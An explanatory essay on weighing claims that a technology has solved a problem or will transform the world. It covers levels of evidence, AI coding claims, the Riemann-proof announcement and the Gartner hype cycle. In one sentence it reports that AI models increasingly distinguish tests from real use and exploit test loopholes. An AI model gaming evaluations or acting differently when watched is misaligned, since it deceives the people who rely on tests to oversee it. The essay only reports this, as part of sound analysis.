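# How to judge claims that a technology has solved a problem or will transform the world

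## The kinds of claim, and the five levels of evidence for them

Companies, researchers and journalists regularly announce that a technology has solved a hard problem or is about to transform the world. Some of these announcements are true, some are false, and many are true of something narrower than most people infer from the headline. Judging one means working out what the speaker claims, what evidence they have, and whether it is the right kind of evidence for that claim. Announcements that sound alike can make different kinds of claim, as three from 2025 and 2026 do.

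On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof," he wrote, referring to Anthropic's AI model, in a statement that Harrison Dupré (2026) quoted the same day in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The proof was written in Lean, a computer language that lets a machine check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, put its length at 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written themselves. A day later the volunteers and specialists who maintain Lean certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities explained in *Lean verification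 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the logic. Two more tools had confirmed that the final theorem was the Riemann hypothesis itself and not an easier statement. Alpöge was claiming to have solved a problem whose exact wording everyone had agreed on long beforehand.

Another kind of claim is that a technology has matched people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) called GPT‑5.2 "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level". The statement rests on GDPval, a test made up of well-specified office and professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as making an accounting spreadsheet or a staffing schedule for an urgent-care clinic. Human experts compared the model's work with a professional's. They rated the model's work better or equally good in 70.9% of comparisons and clearly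 better in 49.8%, so about a fifth were ties and the professional won the remaining 29%.

Another kind of claim is that the world is about to change. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," wrote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can turn back.) Fortune (2025) took this to mean that AI had begun to improve itself, and reported a heated argument about it on social media. Altman was more careful later in the essay. He called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and granted that people still die of disease and that robots do not yet walk the streets. He gave dates for some of his forecasts, such as systems with novel insights in 2026 and useful robots perhaps in 2027, but not for others.

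These claims need very different evidence. Checking a proof can settle the first, while the second needs a fair comparison under stated conditions. The third is a forecast, and nobody can confirm all of it for years. Announcements often mix these kinds of claim. For example, "Coding is solved" could be about a problem, programmers or an industry. It is a "solved claim", a statement that a problem no longer needs human effort or further research, by whatever standard the speaker has in mind.

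### Five levels of evidence

Evidence about a technology comes at five levels, each further from the laboratory than the one before:

1. Success in a test: the technology does well on tasks that somebody chose and scored.
2. Dependable performance in ordinary conditions: it keeps working on whatever cases turn up, without its makers standing by.
3. Adoption: people or organisations take it up and go on using it.
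4. Gain to users: the people who use it end up better off than they would have been without it.
5. Changed outcomes for society: the thing people cared about in the first place, such as deaths or wages or pollution, moves across a whole population.

To see how they differ, suppose a firm sells a handheld device that listens for leaks in water mains. A crew presses it against a pipe junction, and a light comes on if the sound suggests escaping water.

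The firm buries 200 junctions in a test yard, 100 of them leaking and 100 sound. The device flags 96 of the leaking ones and 2 of the sound ones, so it classifies 194 of the 200 correctly, or 97%. The yard is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic or agreed scoring that people use to compare systems. The score is useful because rival devices can be tested on the same 200 junctions. But somebody picked those junctions, so the score may not hold for others.

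Now a town buys the device. Of its 10,000 junctions, 100 leak. Traffic noise and plastic pipes make leaks harder to hear, so the device catches 80 of them, where the yard result would have led the town to expect 96. False alarms are a larger problem. The device still wrongly flags only 2% of intact junctions, but the town has 9,900 of them, so 198 of the 278 holes the crew digs uncover an undamaged pipe. In the yard 98% of alarms were real, but in the town only 29% are. The yard test was honest, and the share fell mainly because half the yard's junctions leaked, compared with 1% of the town's.

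AI systems have their own versions of this gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described performance as "jagged" because leading systems handled difficult tasks but failed at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in an image or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, which leak detectors can't do.

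Suppose the firm reduces false alarms by having crews listen a second time at night, when the streets are quiet, and wrong flags in the town fall from 198 to 20. The device now works dependably, but it may still go unused because crews dislike night shifts or an insurer insists on the old method. Conversely, three hundred water companies might have bought the earlier, unreliable version because a neighbouring company had one, so adoption is poor evidence that a product works. Total adoption figures can also hide large differences between places. Bengio and colleagues found that over half the population used AI in some countries, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

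It is harder to establish that users gain from a technology than that they use it. With the improved device, the town's crew finds 80 leaks in a year, and the firm advertises that number. But the crew used to find 60 a year from wet patches and telephone calls. The device's benefit depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. If the crew would have found 60 again, the device added 20. Suppose each extra leak mended saves £5,000 of water, each of the 20 wasted holes costs £1,000, and rent and staff time come to £50,000. The town gains £100,000, spends £70,000 and ends the year £30,000 ahead. With the original 198 false alarms and the same other costs, it would have lost £148,000. Both results assume the crew would have found 60 leaks without the device, which nobody can observe because the town did buy it. Last year's count is one estimate, though a hard winter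 would make it unreliable. Counts from similar towns that didn't buy the device give a better one.

Another weakness of the brochure is its use of a surrogate outcome, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for the one that matters. Here, the number of leaks found stands in for the water saved. Finding more leaks usually saves more water, but a device that finds pinholes but misses the big, quiet leaks in plastic pipes could find many leaks and save little water. Lines of code are a similar surrogate for useful software, with much the same risk.

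Finally, the region wanted to take less water out of its rivers. Suppose every water company buys the device and ends up £30,000 better off, but pays for it out of the budget for replacing old pipes. Old pipes then burst faster than crews can mend them, and five years later the rivers are no fuller. The companies' accounts correctly show a gain for the users, but the outcome for society has not changed.

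### Matching the evidence to the claim

The levels also apply to the evidence in real announcements. OpenAI's GDPval figure is evidence of success in a test. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the average business user of ChatGPT reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. That is evidence of gain to users, though it relies on their own estimates of how long their work would have taken without it. On dependability, OpenAI advised readers to double-check the model's answers for "anything critical". Altman wrote that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, which is adoption, and that scientists reported being two or three times more productive, which is again a self-reported gain to users. His main claim was about outcomes for society, most of them in the 2030s. Direct evidence of those could not exist in June 2025, so the forecast had to rest on trends and arguments.

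Alpöge's claim needs much less evidence. A theorem verified by a proof checker holds for every user in all conditions, so evidence at the first level can be enough to show that a mathematical problem has been solved. Claiming that the proof, or the AI behind it, will transform mathematics or industry would require evidence from the other levels, and the proof alone supplies little of that. Much of the skill in judging announcements is noticing when a speaker has strong evidence at one level but makes a claim that needs evidence from another.

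The base rate, or how often claims of the same kind have turned out true, is also evidence, though announcements don't include it. In the town with 9,900 sound junctions, an alarm from a good device was weak evidence because leaks were rare. Similarly, an impressive demonstration is weaker evidence when most such demonstrations have led nowhere. It can be hard to decide which claims are of the same kind. The Riemann announcement has a very low base rate if we group it with every announced proof of a famous conjecture, but a very high one if we group it with proofs that Lean has accepted and whose statements have been checked.

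### Two errors and what they cost

Believing a false claim about a technology and dismissing a true one both waste money and sometimes lead to deaths. For example, a hospital might read that software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did very well on old patient records. It buys the software for every ward at £4 million over two years, which would have paid for about 40 nurses over the same period. On the wards, the software raises so many false alarms that it distracts the staff, and they learn to ignore its alarms, even the correct ones.

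Suppose a labour ministry hears that AI will soon do most call-centre work, and officials dismiss the claim because they have heard similar ones before. It turns out to be true, and 50,000 people lose their jobs within a year or so. A retraining scheme takes a year to set up, and the ministry starts on it only when the layoffs begin, so those people wait a year longer than they had to. At £25,000 each, the lost wages come to £1.25 billion, whereas an unneeded scheme would have cost perhaps £100 million.

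Bengio and colleagues call the government's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They were writing about AI's risks, but the same reasoning applies to its benefits. Rapid progress makes the dilemma worse. By their account, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew in one year from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour, so a ministry that waits for last year's evidence to settle will be planning for outdated systems.

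A little arithmetic tells the hospital and the ministry how sure each needs to be. Call *p* the probability that the claim is true, *F* the cost of acting on it if it is false, and *M* the cost of waiting if it is true. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

For the hospital, *F* is £4 million. If waiting a year for better evidence would forgo £1 million of benefit, it should buy only if it thinks the claim is at least 80% likely to be true. For the ministry, *F* is £100 million and *M* is £1.25 billion, so the threshold is about 7%. The hospital could be right to wait and the ministry right to act even if they agreed on how likely AI claims are to be true. These sums leave out a lot, including the effects on patients, and they treat the choice as all or nothing, which it rarely is. If the hospital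 can try the software on one ward for three months for £100,000, *F* falls to that amount and the threshold for running the trial is about 9%.

The same thinking sets the order of the checks, from least to most effort. Restating a claim so that somebody could find it false takes minutes. It takes an evening to compare the claim with the fate of similar earlier claims and with the hype cycle, the consultancy Gartner's curve on which expectations of a technology peak, collapse and partly recover. Tracing an announcement back to its evidence and reading the benchmark score closely might take a day. Finding out whether a system works dependably, whether its users gain, and whether outcomes for society or the whole economy have changed can take years and usually requires somebody else's data. A rough probability is useful from the start, but a careful one is worth estimating only after these checks.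 Many claims fail the early checks or turn out to be narrower than they sounded. The rest are by then precise enough to show which of the slower measurements matter. A claim about a test score, for example, can be judged without a hospital's mortality figures.

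## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

People who argue over an announcement that "coding is solved" may agree about the facts and disagree only about what "solved" means, so restating the claim in a form that some observation could prove wrong often ends the argument.

### What "solved" can mean

Game theorists define "solved" precisely. In a 1994 thesis, the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis defined three grades of solution for two-player games. A game has an ultra-weak solution once somebody has proved what the result will be if both sides play perfectly from the opening position, even if nobody knows how to play that way. The standard example is Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. John Nash proved that the first player can always force a win, but his proof doesn't show how. A weak solution includes a strategy that secures the result from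 the opening position against any opponent. A strong solution gives the best move in every legal position, including ones that a perfect player would never reach.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues published *Checkers Is Solved*, which reported the end of a computation begun in 1989. They proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. This is a weak solution, meaning that a program that follows it never loses from the usual starting position. The game has about 500 billion billion positions, but the proof needed only a tiny fraction of them and offers no guidance in many of the others. Even this claim, which is about as solid as such claims get, covers less than most people would guess from the title. Chess programs have been able to beat every living player for about two decades without solving chess in any of Allis's senses.

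Mathematicians call a problem solved when a proof settles the question, even if the proof shows that what was asked for is impossible. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the solution in 1970 by proving that no such method exists.

When engineers call a problem solved, they mean that a known method works dependably at an acceptable cost. Bridging a 50-metre river is a solved problem. Bridges occasionally fall down, but engineers know roughly how often and why, and a town can order one at a predictable price. Unlike a theorem, which a single counterexample disproves, an engineering solution can fail and still count as a solution if the failures are rare and do little enough damage.

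In marketing, "solved" may mean only a high score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay with data from inside the company, reports that AI models' scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. In this benchmark, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Anthropic called the benchmark "saturated", a careful word because it describes only the test. A company that called bug-fixing "solved" on the same evidence would be claiming that models fix bugs dependably in ordinary conditions, based only on test results.

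### What "transformative" can mean

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to clarify the word "transformative" by separating three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to one sector, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI could bring such change to most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would bring change comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Other writers use "transformative AI" only for the top level. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 by comparison with those two revolutions.

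The levels are far apart. Near the top end, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, studied in 2021 whether AI could cause "explosive growth", meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year the world economy would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Somebody who says that AI is transformative because programmers now work differently may be right at the narrow level without having made any claim about explosive growth.

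Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definitions also depend on the *potential* for change. Claims that use them are hard to refute, because a technology that has changed nothing in ten years might still have potential. A testable claim needs a quantity and a date, for example "world output will grow by more than 30% in at least one year before 2040".

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a common name for AI with broadly human abilities, has the same problem. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it under several published families of definition, using the same evidence about the systems each time. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on stages of capability, psychological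 testing and how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another judge might change a verdict or two, but the verdicts would still differ across definitions.

### A form to fill in

Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" hides at least three choices: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Most announcements hide more. Writing them out under seven headings brings them into view:

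1. Task: what the system does, with a verb and an object. "Writes code" and "builds software" are different tasks.
2. Range of cases: everything of that kind, or only some of it, such as small projects or common languages.
3. Standard of success: a passed test, work that an expert would accept, or fewer errors than a named group of people make.
4. Human help allowed: who gives the instructions, who checks and repairs the result, and how skilled those people are.
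5. Cost: money and time, including the time of the people under heading 4.
6. Date: when the claim became true, or when it will.
7. What would show the claim false: an observation that somebody could actually make by that date.

Human help and cost are the easiest to leave out. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, likes to cite the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from one programming language into another. *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the developer Jared Sumner took six days with Claude, and that Cherny estimates a human team would have needed about a year. A Chinese summary of a later talk, 虎嗅网's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), gives 11 days for what looks like the same job. Either figure is impressive, but the form has other lines to fill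 in. Lichtenberg notes that Sumner created Bun and knows it better than anybody alive, so the human help was about the best available. The year is only Cherny's estimate, since no human team did the job for comparison.

Speakers rarely fill in every line. A fair judge writes out the weakest and strongest readings that the words allow, and perhaps one or two in between, and assesses each separately. This avoids picking the silliest reading of a blank in order to dismiss it, or the most exciting one in order to believe it.

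### Is coding "largely solved"?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. In February 2026 Cherny talked about his on *Lenny's Podcast*. In the transcript on the website Versolexis, the key sentence is that coding is "largely solved—at least for the kind of programming that I do". Soon afterwards the qualification had gone. Coding was "pretty much solved", and over the next few months would become "increasingly solved for every kind of codebase and tech stack". (A codebase is all the code of a project, and a tech stack is the set of languages and tools behind it.)

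In the same conversation, Cherny said that he had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025 and was submitting 10 to 30 pull requests a day. A pull request is a proposed change to a software project, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or rejects. Claude reviewed every pull request at Anthropic, but a person still looked at each one afterwards because Cherny did not think "totally hands-off" work was possible yet.

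Little of this reached the headlines. The episode page for Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code* has the subtitle "What happens after coding is solved". The headline of Munis (2026), *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, was that software engineers could go extinct within the year. Cherny actually forecast that the *title* "software engineer" would start to be replaced by "builder".

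In May 2026 the journalist Casey Newton objected to Cherny that coding also takes judgment and taste. "The critique is totally right," Cherny answered in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said his own codebases were small and fairly new, but coding was "not solved yet" for customers such as NASA, which have big, complicated ones. He added that typing code used to fill perhaps half of his day, and he spent the rest talking to users, planning and debugging. By August he was calling coding close to solved for most development tasks, according to 虎嗅网.

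His words will bear at least four readings.

| Reading | What would show it false | Cherny's own position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code writes the code I ask for: an expert directs it on a small, recent codebase and reviews the result | The expert often has to rewrite code by hand | True since November 2025 |
| It does the same on any codebase, however old or large | Teams with large, old codebases still write much of their code by hand | Expected in February "over the next few months"; not yet true in May |
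| Its code needs no human check | Reviewers go on finding serious errors that the agent missed | Not true in February; in June a human still approved each change |
| It replaces software engineers | Firms with the best agents still need as many people, under any title, to decide what to build and see that it works | The title fades, but 100 times more people write code or direct agents that do |

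The evidence for the top row is good. It comes from Cherny, who sells the product, but he is describing his own working day, and many others describe theirs the same way. He told Platformer that when he asked a couple of hundred founders at the start-up programme Y Combinator whether Claude Code wrote all their code, half raised their hands. One person had only human-written code. Tiny new companies have small, new codebases, though, so this is more evidence for the top row and hardly any for the next one.

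On human checking, Cherny told Lichtenberg's conference audience that a team of Claude reviewers catches "pretty much every bug". But when Anthropic applied automated review to past changes, it found that Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Those bugs had already got past Anthropic's own engineers, so they were harder than average, and catching a third of them is a real gain. Still, an unsupervised system would have let the other two thirds through.

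The claim in the bottom row does worst. Cherny said in February that Anthropic had roughly quadrupled its engineering team in a year, and in May that his own team could not hire good engineers fast enough. A company might grow like this and still need fewer engineers for each product, so the hiring doesn't settle what will happen at other companies. But it shows that "coding is solved", in the sense Cherny can defend, is compatible with growing demand for engineers. If typing was half the job, a tool that does all the typing still leaves engineers the other half, and may increase the amount of that work.

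### Ninety per cent of which code?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prediction in March 2025 that looks much easier to judge, because it has a number and a date. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

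Most of the form is easy to fill in. The task is writing code, the human help is specification and design, and the date for the 90% falls between June and September 2025. The range of cases is harder to fill in, because "the code" could mean all the code in the world, all professional code, or the code at Anthropic. It could include only code that people merge into a shared codebase, or also scripts that somebody runs once and deletes.

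AI's share of a team's code can depend heavily on which code you count. Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines in a week, 5,000 of them written by AI. It also runs 40,000 lines of throwaway scripts, 39,000 of them written by AI. AI wrote 50% of the merged code but 88% of all the code.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assessed the prediction in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Greenblatt read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code, because it looked much less accurate for the whole industry. AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but the company average was more like 50%. Counting all code that was at all useful, including one-off scripts, brought the share closer to 90%. Greenblatt estimated these figures from public remarks and private conversations with employees, as Anthropic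 had not published better ones.

Amodei defended the prediction twice. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code and that people thought he had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". This is a fair reply to anyone who confused a share of code with a share of jobs, which he never predicted. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code. "On many teams," Amodei replied, "not uniformly." He thus gave up the claim that the figure held across the whole company, but Greenblatt complained that journalists repeated the first statement.

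Still, one missed date is weak evidence against a forecaster. Greenblatt reads "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success by the sixth month, and such forecasts should fail about a third of the time. Amodei's unwillingness to call the forecast a miss is a bigger concern for anyone relying on his next one.

Later figures vary widely, and so do the things they count. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, collected several that January. Cherny said AI wrote 100% of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the code in the rest of Anthropic, while a company spokesperson said 70% to 90%. Microsoft's chief executive had said about 30% in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic has since given a firmer figure of more than 80%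 of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025.

AI was probably still writing a little less than 90% of Anthropic's merged code eight months after the deadline, so Amodei was wrong about the date. But anyone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025, when AI's share had only just begun to climb, was further from the truth than he was.

John Gruber had expected to make fun of Amodei's prediction, but a year later, in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), he conceded that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code. He thought Amodei had missed the reason, which was that people were using AI to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people still type 100 lines a day and AI adds 900 lines of new programs, AI's share is 90% even though it has replaced none of the code people were already writing.

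### Why a share of code is not a speed

An engineer who has AI write 90% of their code may work faster or slower than before, depending on how long it takes to instruct the AI and check its work. Suppose writing code used to take half the engineer's week. If instructing and checking take no time, a week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, and the engineer is about 1.8 times as fast. If they take half as long as writing the same code by hand, the work takes 0.775 of a week, and the engineer is about 1.3 times as fast. If they take 20% longer than writing it by hand, because the AI's mistakes are hard to find, the work takes 1.09 weeks, and the engineer is slower than before.

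In general, for a fixed amount of work,

speed = 1 / (1 − *c* × *s* × (1 − *r*)),

where *c* is the fraction of time that went on coding before, *s* is the AI's share of the code, and *r* is the engineer's time on AI-written code compared with writing it by hand. Whether the engineer gains or loses depends on whether *r* is below or above 1, and *s* gives no clue to that.

The amount of code per person is a better guide, though still a surrogate. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, calculated the size of the overstatement using a standard economic formula. In this formula, a researcher's output is (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β), where β is the share of time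 that coding used to take. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. If β is one fifth, it gives only about 1.5 times the output.

AI also tends to write more lines for the same result. One calculation adjusted for this and for the likelihood that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, which lowered Kwa's range to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and other people at METR disagree with the modelling. These estimates are all based on lines of code, so they cannot replace a measurement of finished work.

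Kwa's figures also show that the share of code written by AI reveals little once it is high. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic's staff merged 2.5 times as much code per person as before AI, and AI already wrote most of it. The multiple rose to 5.8 and then 8 over the next two quarters. Merged code per person therefore more than tripled, while AI's share, already above half, could not have doubled. Cherny seems to agree. In a French report, *Boris Cherny, le créateur de «Claude Code», l'outil de codage génératif d'Anthropic*, he accepts that the percentage of code written by AI no longer reveals much about AI's impact, now that so many engineers let it write theirs.

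## Asking what the hype cycle can predict

Once a claim is precise enough to test, the record of earlier technologies gives some idea of how likely it is to be true. Many people base their view of that record on Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations for a technology peak, collapse and partly recover. Enthusiasts cite the cycle to argue that a disappointing technology will recover, and sceptics cite it to argue that an exciting one is about to crash. Both use it as a forecast, which works only if most technologies follow the curve.

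### How Gartner draws the curve

David Gerard, a system administrator and critic of blockchain, traces the idea to a 1992 magazine article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick had noticed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computing department. In RexxInfo's *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* he recalls that Gartner adopted his "hype curve", "often without crediting me". The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn adapted it in 1995, and Gartner now divides it into five phases:

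1. Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or early demonstration attracts publicity, often before any usable product exists.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations: the press reports some successes, usually alongside many failures.
3. Trough of Disillusionment: trials fail to deliver, interest fades, and some suppliers go out of business.
4. Slope of Enlightenment: improved products appear, and more companies learn where the technology helps.
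5. Plateau of Productivity: mainstream adoption takes off.

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, give rough adoption figures for the last two phases. At the start of the slope, often well under 5% of the potential market has adopted the technology. The plateau begins at about 30%.

The hype cycle's axes have no units, and their meaning has shifted. In 2003 the vertical axis was visibility and the horizontal axis was maturity. About ten years later Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the curve with Fenn, explained in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’* that visibility was only a symptom and that the vertical axis now stood for expectations, meaning people's belief in the technology's future value. In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* the horizontal axis relates those expectations to the value the technology has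 proved over time.

Gartner uses the same curve for every technology. Its analysts agree on where a technology such as 3D printing belongs on the curve, rather than measuring expectations year by year and plotting the result. According to Linden and Fenn, they go mainly by the amount of hype in the early phases and give more weight to performance and adoption later. Raskino listed stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries among the things they look at. A technology can have different positions for different uses. Linden and Fenn's example was speech recognition, which could be on the slope in call centres while still in the trough on desktop computers.

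The hype cycle chart has no separate line for technologies that never peaked, or that fell and stayed down. Raskino described the curve as a wave of social excitement joined to a slower rise in use, so its left and right sides also track different things. Excitement can build around any technology, but use rises only for those that succeed, so the curve's recovery describes only the ones that succeeded.

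### Gartner's case for it

Gartner sells the curve to companies deciding when to buy. Linden and Fenn's main advice was that a company should neither adopt a technology because it is fashionable nor ignore it because it has gone out of fashion. Raskino gave the example of food retailers that kept investing in web commerce and loyalty cards through the disappointing years and did better than those that didn't. The advice guards against both believing false claims and dismissing true ones. It requires only that some technologies recover, even if most don't, and that publicity is a poor guide to which ones will. Linden and Fenn called the curve educational and recommended other methods for ranking a company's own options.

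But they also wrote that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. On a page about the 2025 chart, Gartner still describes technologies as "inevitably" failing to meet early expectations, though it doesn't apply the word to their recovery. Gartner accepts that "some fall off along the way", and Raskino said that only about 40% of the innovations it tracked reached the plateau. Linden and Fenn named instant messaging and text messages as technologies that had skipped both the peak and the trough.

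In Hot Air's *The never ending technology hype cycle* (2014), Fenn defends the recovery by arguing that a technology that truly holds promise usually doesn't die, because engineers keep working on it in garages and well-funded laboratories. This is plausible, but it is testable only if somebody lists the promising technologies before their fate is known. Otherwise, anyone can say that a technology that died never held promise.

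The lack of a deadline causes the same difficulty. Gartner's 2024 page gives three to five years as the typical time to move along the curve. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for fast technologies, five to eight for normal ones and up to two decades for slow ones, while Raskino spoke of 10 to 30 years. Anyone defending a technology that has spent a decade in the trough can therefore say it needs another two decades.

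### What happened to the technologies on the charts

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies mature. On their account, hype is real and worth studying, but the cycle may not describe it accurately.

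Another approach is to compare Gartner's placements with an outside measure of attention. *Gap Analysis between Hype Cycles and Trends in Digital Media* (2022) did this for 17 technologies, using sources such as search traffic. Such data can show whether attention peaked when Gartner thought it did. But they are only a proxy for expectations, because people also search for a product after bad news, such as reports of it catching fire.

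The best-known review is *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), by the technology investor Michael Mullany. He went through every Gartner chart for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016, which together named some 200 technologies. More than 50 of these appeared in only one year. He concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", a line quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*. He thought people believed in the cycle because they remember the technologies that succeeded and forget the rest, and because they unconsciously remember old predictions as more accurate than they were.

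A technology that appears only once on Gartner's yearly chart hasn't necessarily failed. Gartner chooses the chart's entries from about 2,000 technologies that it profiles, so it may drop one to make room for another. A technology's name can also change. Raskino noted that "application service provider", a label with a bad reputation, came back as "software as a service". Gerard points out that smartphones appeared on the slope in 2006 without ever having been at the peak. But if a technology typically takes at least three years to move through the cycle, a single appearance is no evidence that it did so. At least a quarter of the technologies on Mullany's list therefore can't be counted as support for the curve.

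In August 2024 The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and some analysis of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover. The Economist did not say how many technologies it had traced or what it counted as recovery. It also quoted Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who called the underlying data "vibe-based".

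Analysts can disagree about whether a technology followed the hype cycle. The Economist gave cloud computing as an example of a technology that rose in nearly a straight line, with no euphoria and no bust. Raskino, in his interview with The Irish Times, had put it at the top of the Peak of Inflated Expectations. The estimate of "a fifth" could therefore change a good deal with different judges.

Counts like these also depend on their timing. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among "ghost" technologies, which worked but had too few interested customers. Anyone counting that year would have scored it as a failure, but much of the world now watches television that way. They put artificial intelligence among the "phoenix" technologies, which keep cycling between enthusiasm and disillusionment. Some of The Economist's six in ten may still recover, so its figure for failures is probably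 a little high.

### Why expectations overshoot

Hot Air points out that a new idea might reach magazine covers in a few months but take years or decades to become a good product, so publicity comes first. To explain why the publicity is so often too optimistic, sociologists of expectations have studied what promises do for the people who make them.

*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) argued that promises turn into requirements. One of its cases was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. In a made-up example, a university team announces that its new battery could double the range of an electric car within five years. The announcement helps it win a grant, and the grant agreement turns "could double" into a target with yearly milestones. A carmaker hears about it and starts its own programme, because it can't risk a rival getting there first. Start-ups hire chemists.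 Several hundred people now have jobs that depend on the promise, and anyone who says publicly that ten years would be more realistic may lose the next round of funding to a team that still says five.

Everyone in this story can honestly repeat the optimistic figure, and their reasons for doing so are the same whether or not the battery will work. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) treats such optimism as especially important before a product reaches the market, when investment must continue although nobody has yet shown that the product is useful. Its example is clinical biotechnology, including gene therapy. The height of a peak is therefore better evidence of how much money and staff a field needs than of whether its technology works. Similarly, the fall may follow a missed milestone, which could mean that the battery is impossible or that it needs another five years.

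Excessive expectations can also help a technology succeed. In The Economist's account, Victorian investors lost money in a railway bubble, but the companies used the capital to build lines across Britain. The dotcom crash of 2000 brought down 135 large internet companies, but telecoms firms had already laid the fibre-optic cables that today's internet runs on. Both booms funded infrastructure that outlasted the hype. When a boom mostly funds advertising, less useful infrastructure remains afterwards.

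### Amara's law

People often quote Amara's law alongside the hype cycle, as KDnuggets' *More than the Hype* (2017) does. Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, said that we tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

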